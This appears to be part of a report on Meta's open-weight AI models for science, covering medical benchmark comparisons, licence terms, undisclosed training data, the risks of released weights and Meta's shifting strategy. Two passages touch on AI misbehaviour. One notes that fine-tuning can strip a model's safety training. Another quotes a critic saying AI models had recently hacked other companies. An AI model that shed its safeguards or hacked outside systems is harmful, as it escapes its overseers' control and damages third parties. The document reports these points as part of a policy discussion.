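*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 in an earlier study. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers all worked at Harvard or its teaching hospitals, not at either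 company.

Llama could have seen some of the cases in training, so the researchers also tested it on 22 published after its training ended. It did about as well, at 73 per cent, but they gave no GPT-4 result for these cases. The comparison also favoured Meta's model in one respect, because GPT-4 had come out more than a year earlier.

Later results are mixed:

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
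|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks in many languages | 77.25% | 74.74% (gpt-oss-120B) |
| Radiology protocols, every item correct | 76% (GPT-5-Thinking) | 41% (gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3, tied) |

The first row comes from *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which tested 12 closed and 44 open-weight models. The researchers set OpenAI's GPT-5 models to "minimal" reasoning, which may have narrowed the gap. The highest-scoring Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 71.94 per cent.

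The second row is from *Influence of structured output constraints*, in which models had to choose the type of scan, the body region, the timing of the contrast dye and the urgency. Open and closed models were close on most of the individual items, but small differences grow when every item has to be right. A model that got each of four independent items right 95 per cent of the time would get all four right in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for a model that got each right 80 per cent of the time. A hospital that looked only at single-item scores would badly underestimate the difference in fully correct answers.

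*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested models on recent cases that they were unlikely to have seen in training. Closed models generally did better, but the open gpt-oss-120B scored 25.0 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro. These low scores are a reason for caution about both open and closed models.

Other work suggests that the newest large open models are catching up with closed ones. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found them competitive at drawing conclusions from health research, although a small open model did much worse. The developers hadn't disclosed when the models' training data ended, so the answers may have been in some of that data. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, two of the three models with the best overall trade-offs were open-weight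 or open-access. The open-weight models were also more cautious and more likely to point out conflicting data, which a doctor may value more than a slightly higher score.

All of these studies used models that came out before Muse Spark Open. They also have little bearing on much of the work covered at the summit, because language models made up only 25 per cent of the foundation model use that Trišović and colleagues counted, while image models made up 62 per cent. For example, GPT-5's results on radiology protocols don't help a cell biologist choose between DINOv3 and another open image model.

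The most capable general models, though, are closed. Unreleased models solved famous mathematical problems in late 2026, and Meta's own best model, Muse Wonder, is closed too. Scientists' use of closed models also grew faster between 2020 and 2023, by 423 per cent a year against 24 per cent for open ones, according to Trišović and colleagues, though from a much smaller base.

### What the licences allow

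Meta's models come with different terms:

| Model | Licence | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | FAIR Chemistry License | Allowed | Limits on purpose and location; users must identify themselves to download it |
| DINOv3 | DINOv3 License | Allowed | No military, weapons, nuclear or espionage uses; papers must acknowledge the model |
| SAM 3 | SAM License | Allowed | Much the same as DINOv3 |
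| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Allowed, but large hosting companies need a separate agreement | No military or critical infrastructure uses; products must carry a label |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Users must keep the copyright and licence notices |

Only Muse Glimmer has a standard open source licence. The others permit most university research, but their conditions can affect work in unexpected fields. For example, a national laboratory might need legal advice before using DINOv3 on images of reactor fuel.

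Reports differ on which companies need a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, wrote that a company needs one if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gave the threshold as $20 million a month and applied it to any company that deploys the model. Lambert also wrote that the terms cover the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether a laboratory can safely use those outputs to train another model. The licence allows internal research, however.

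Lambert expects many users to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Lax enforcement would be little help to a hospital, because its lawyers will read the licence before anyone installs the model.

Meta's licence terms have become stricter. DINOv2 and SAM 2 have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while their successors have Meta's own. If the Pittsburgh wheelchair team moves from DINOv2 to DINOv3, it will have to accept the new restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found the same trend among other developers, with fewer downloads going to models under fully open licences and more to models with usage policies. Developers can argue that a usage policy gives them some legal means of acting against misuse, but it won't stop someone willing to break the law.

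### Missing training data

*MeditronFO* (2026), which compares medical language models, found that the original training data was secret for every major open-weight model that others had adapted for medicine, including Meta's Llama. Developers often have good reasons to withhold data, such as copyright, privacy and competition. Users can partly make up for this with new test cases, as Buckley and colleagues did, but tests only detect problems that someone thought to look for.

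The dispute over Open DAC 2023 shows the value of publishing data, since outsiders found the errors by examining the released dataset. Outsiders cannot examine DINOv3's training images in the same way. UMA's training data are public, so chemists can study the sources of its errors much more closely than biologists can study the sources of DINOv3's errors.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can switch it off or block a user. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can do neither. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. Fine-tuning can also remove much of a model's safety training.

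This matters most in biology, because knowledge that helps scientists design medicines could also help someone cause harm. Software that outlines plant tissue adds little risk, but a very capable general model or one trained on biological sequences calls for more care.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued that misuse of this kind has been rare, although harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades. He wants governments to control dangerous materials rather than knowledge and to approve new treatments faster. He also wrote that the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a change at that point could affect only future releases. His point about materials is stronger, because a plan is of little use without the materials it requires.

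Developers can lower the risk by testing a model before release, leaving certain data out of its training or keeping the most capable version closed. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data of its Evo 2 genome model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model had met the company's thresholds for release. But Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders had no chance to raise problems while the company could still hold the model back.

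Most governments have not banned open weights. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring the risks of open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. The European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption therefore does not cover the most advanced models.

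### How far science can rely on Meta

In November 2022, Meta put Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, on a public website. The model wrote convincing articles with invented facts and references, and Meta closed the site after three days. The weights remained available, so researchers could still study what had gone wrong.

In spring 2023, Meta cut the team behind ESMFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The team had published predicted shapes for more than 600 million proteins. Biologists could keep using its models but had to look elsewhere for new ones. Former members founded the company EvolutionaryScale, and in 2025 its team joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

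Meta ended FAIR's independence in June 2025 by making it part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to labindex's *Meta*. That October, the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them at FAIR. FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, left the next month to start his own company.

Meta's position on open language models also changed. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, reported in July 2025 that Zuckerberg was becoming more selective about what to release, citing the risks of superintelligence. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and *Life After Llama* described this as a turn away from the company's open-weights strategy. Ars Technica reported that Zuckerberg promised at the time to include open models in the Muse family.

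He kept that promise with Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October. But the second model was a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta had already launched version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Scientists who want open weights from Meta should therefore expect a model some way behind the company's best.

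Many researchers had already moved from Llama to other models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Dunivin, of the University of Stuttgart, identified 157,446 papers that used language models. Among papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight one. Llama's share fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, while 22.0 per cent used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in these papers. Dunivin concludes that the growth of open models doesn't reflect a general commitment to open science, because cost, language and local availability also affect the choice.

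This makes relying on Meta less worrying, since researchers evidently can switch to another language model. Switching would be harder for a group that has built its software and expertise around UMA or DINOv3. But the reversals affected Meta's language models far more than these tools. FAIR kept releasing scientific models throughout, including UMA, DINOv3 and SAM 3 in 2025 and TRIBE v2 in 2026.

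### Why Meta gives models away

Zuckerberg's essay presents open source mainly as a way to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling superintelligence. He thinks people are safer if many of them have powerful AI systems that keep one another in check. He expects scientific discovery to be among the most valuable uses, and names Biohub's open models of cells and proteins as an example. He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

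Meta also has commercial reasons for open release. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that the company may want to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, reassure investors and win political support. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* noted that the letter leaves out advertising, which pays for the models and brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. A company that makes its money from advertising loses less by giving a model away than one that makes its money by selling access. Meta can also use any tools that outsiders build for the model.

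Meta now sells access to its models too, so a free version can compete with its own service. This may help explain why the Muse Spark Open licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate deal. It is also a reason to doubt that Meta will keep opening its best models if that business grows.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted one critic, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI but favours controllable tools for scientific breakthroughs. UMA and SAM 3 seem to fit that description much better than superintelligence does.

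Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open source AI is important. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones, and called for support beyond corporate interests.

### Public and non-profit providers

Such support already exists in science. Stanford HAI found that most AI models made for science come from universities and government institutions, while companies dominate general-purpose AI. The University of Cambridge and its partners built MACE-MP-0, which does much the same job as UMA for materials. The Flatiron Institute, a research centre funded by the Simons Foundation, helped create two open models, AION-1 for astronomy and Walrus for fluid physics.

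Public and non-profit groups are often more open than Meta. *MeditronFO* adapted three general language models to medicine: Apertus from Switzerland, OLMo-2 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and the EU-supported EuroLLM. The resulting models were the only ones in its comparison whose data, code and licence were all open. A hospital could trace an error in one of these models to the training data, which it can't do with Llama or Muse Spark Open.

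Their main disadvantage is that they are smaller. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Muse Spark Open's total, and few universities can afford to train anything close to the largest models. Size matters less for specialised work. Stanford HAI reports that a protein model with 111 million parameters beat the previous best methods on a standard benchmark, and that a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion.

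Non-profit status doesn't guarantee stability either. Governments cut research budgets, and foundations depend on their donors. Biohub, for instance, wouldn't protect biologists if Zuckerberg changed his mind, because he funds it too.

Universities can reduce their dependence on Meta without matching its spending. The expensive calculations in Open Molecules 2025 are already public, so another group could use them to train a successor to UMA if Meta stopped developing it.
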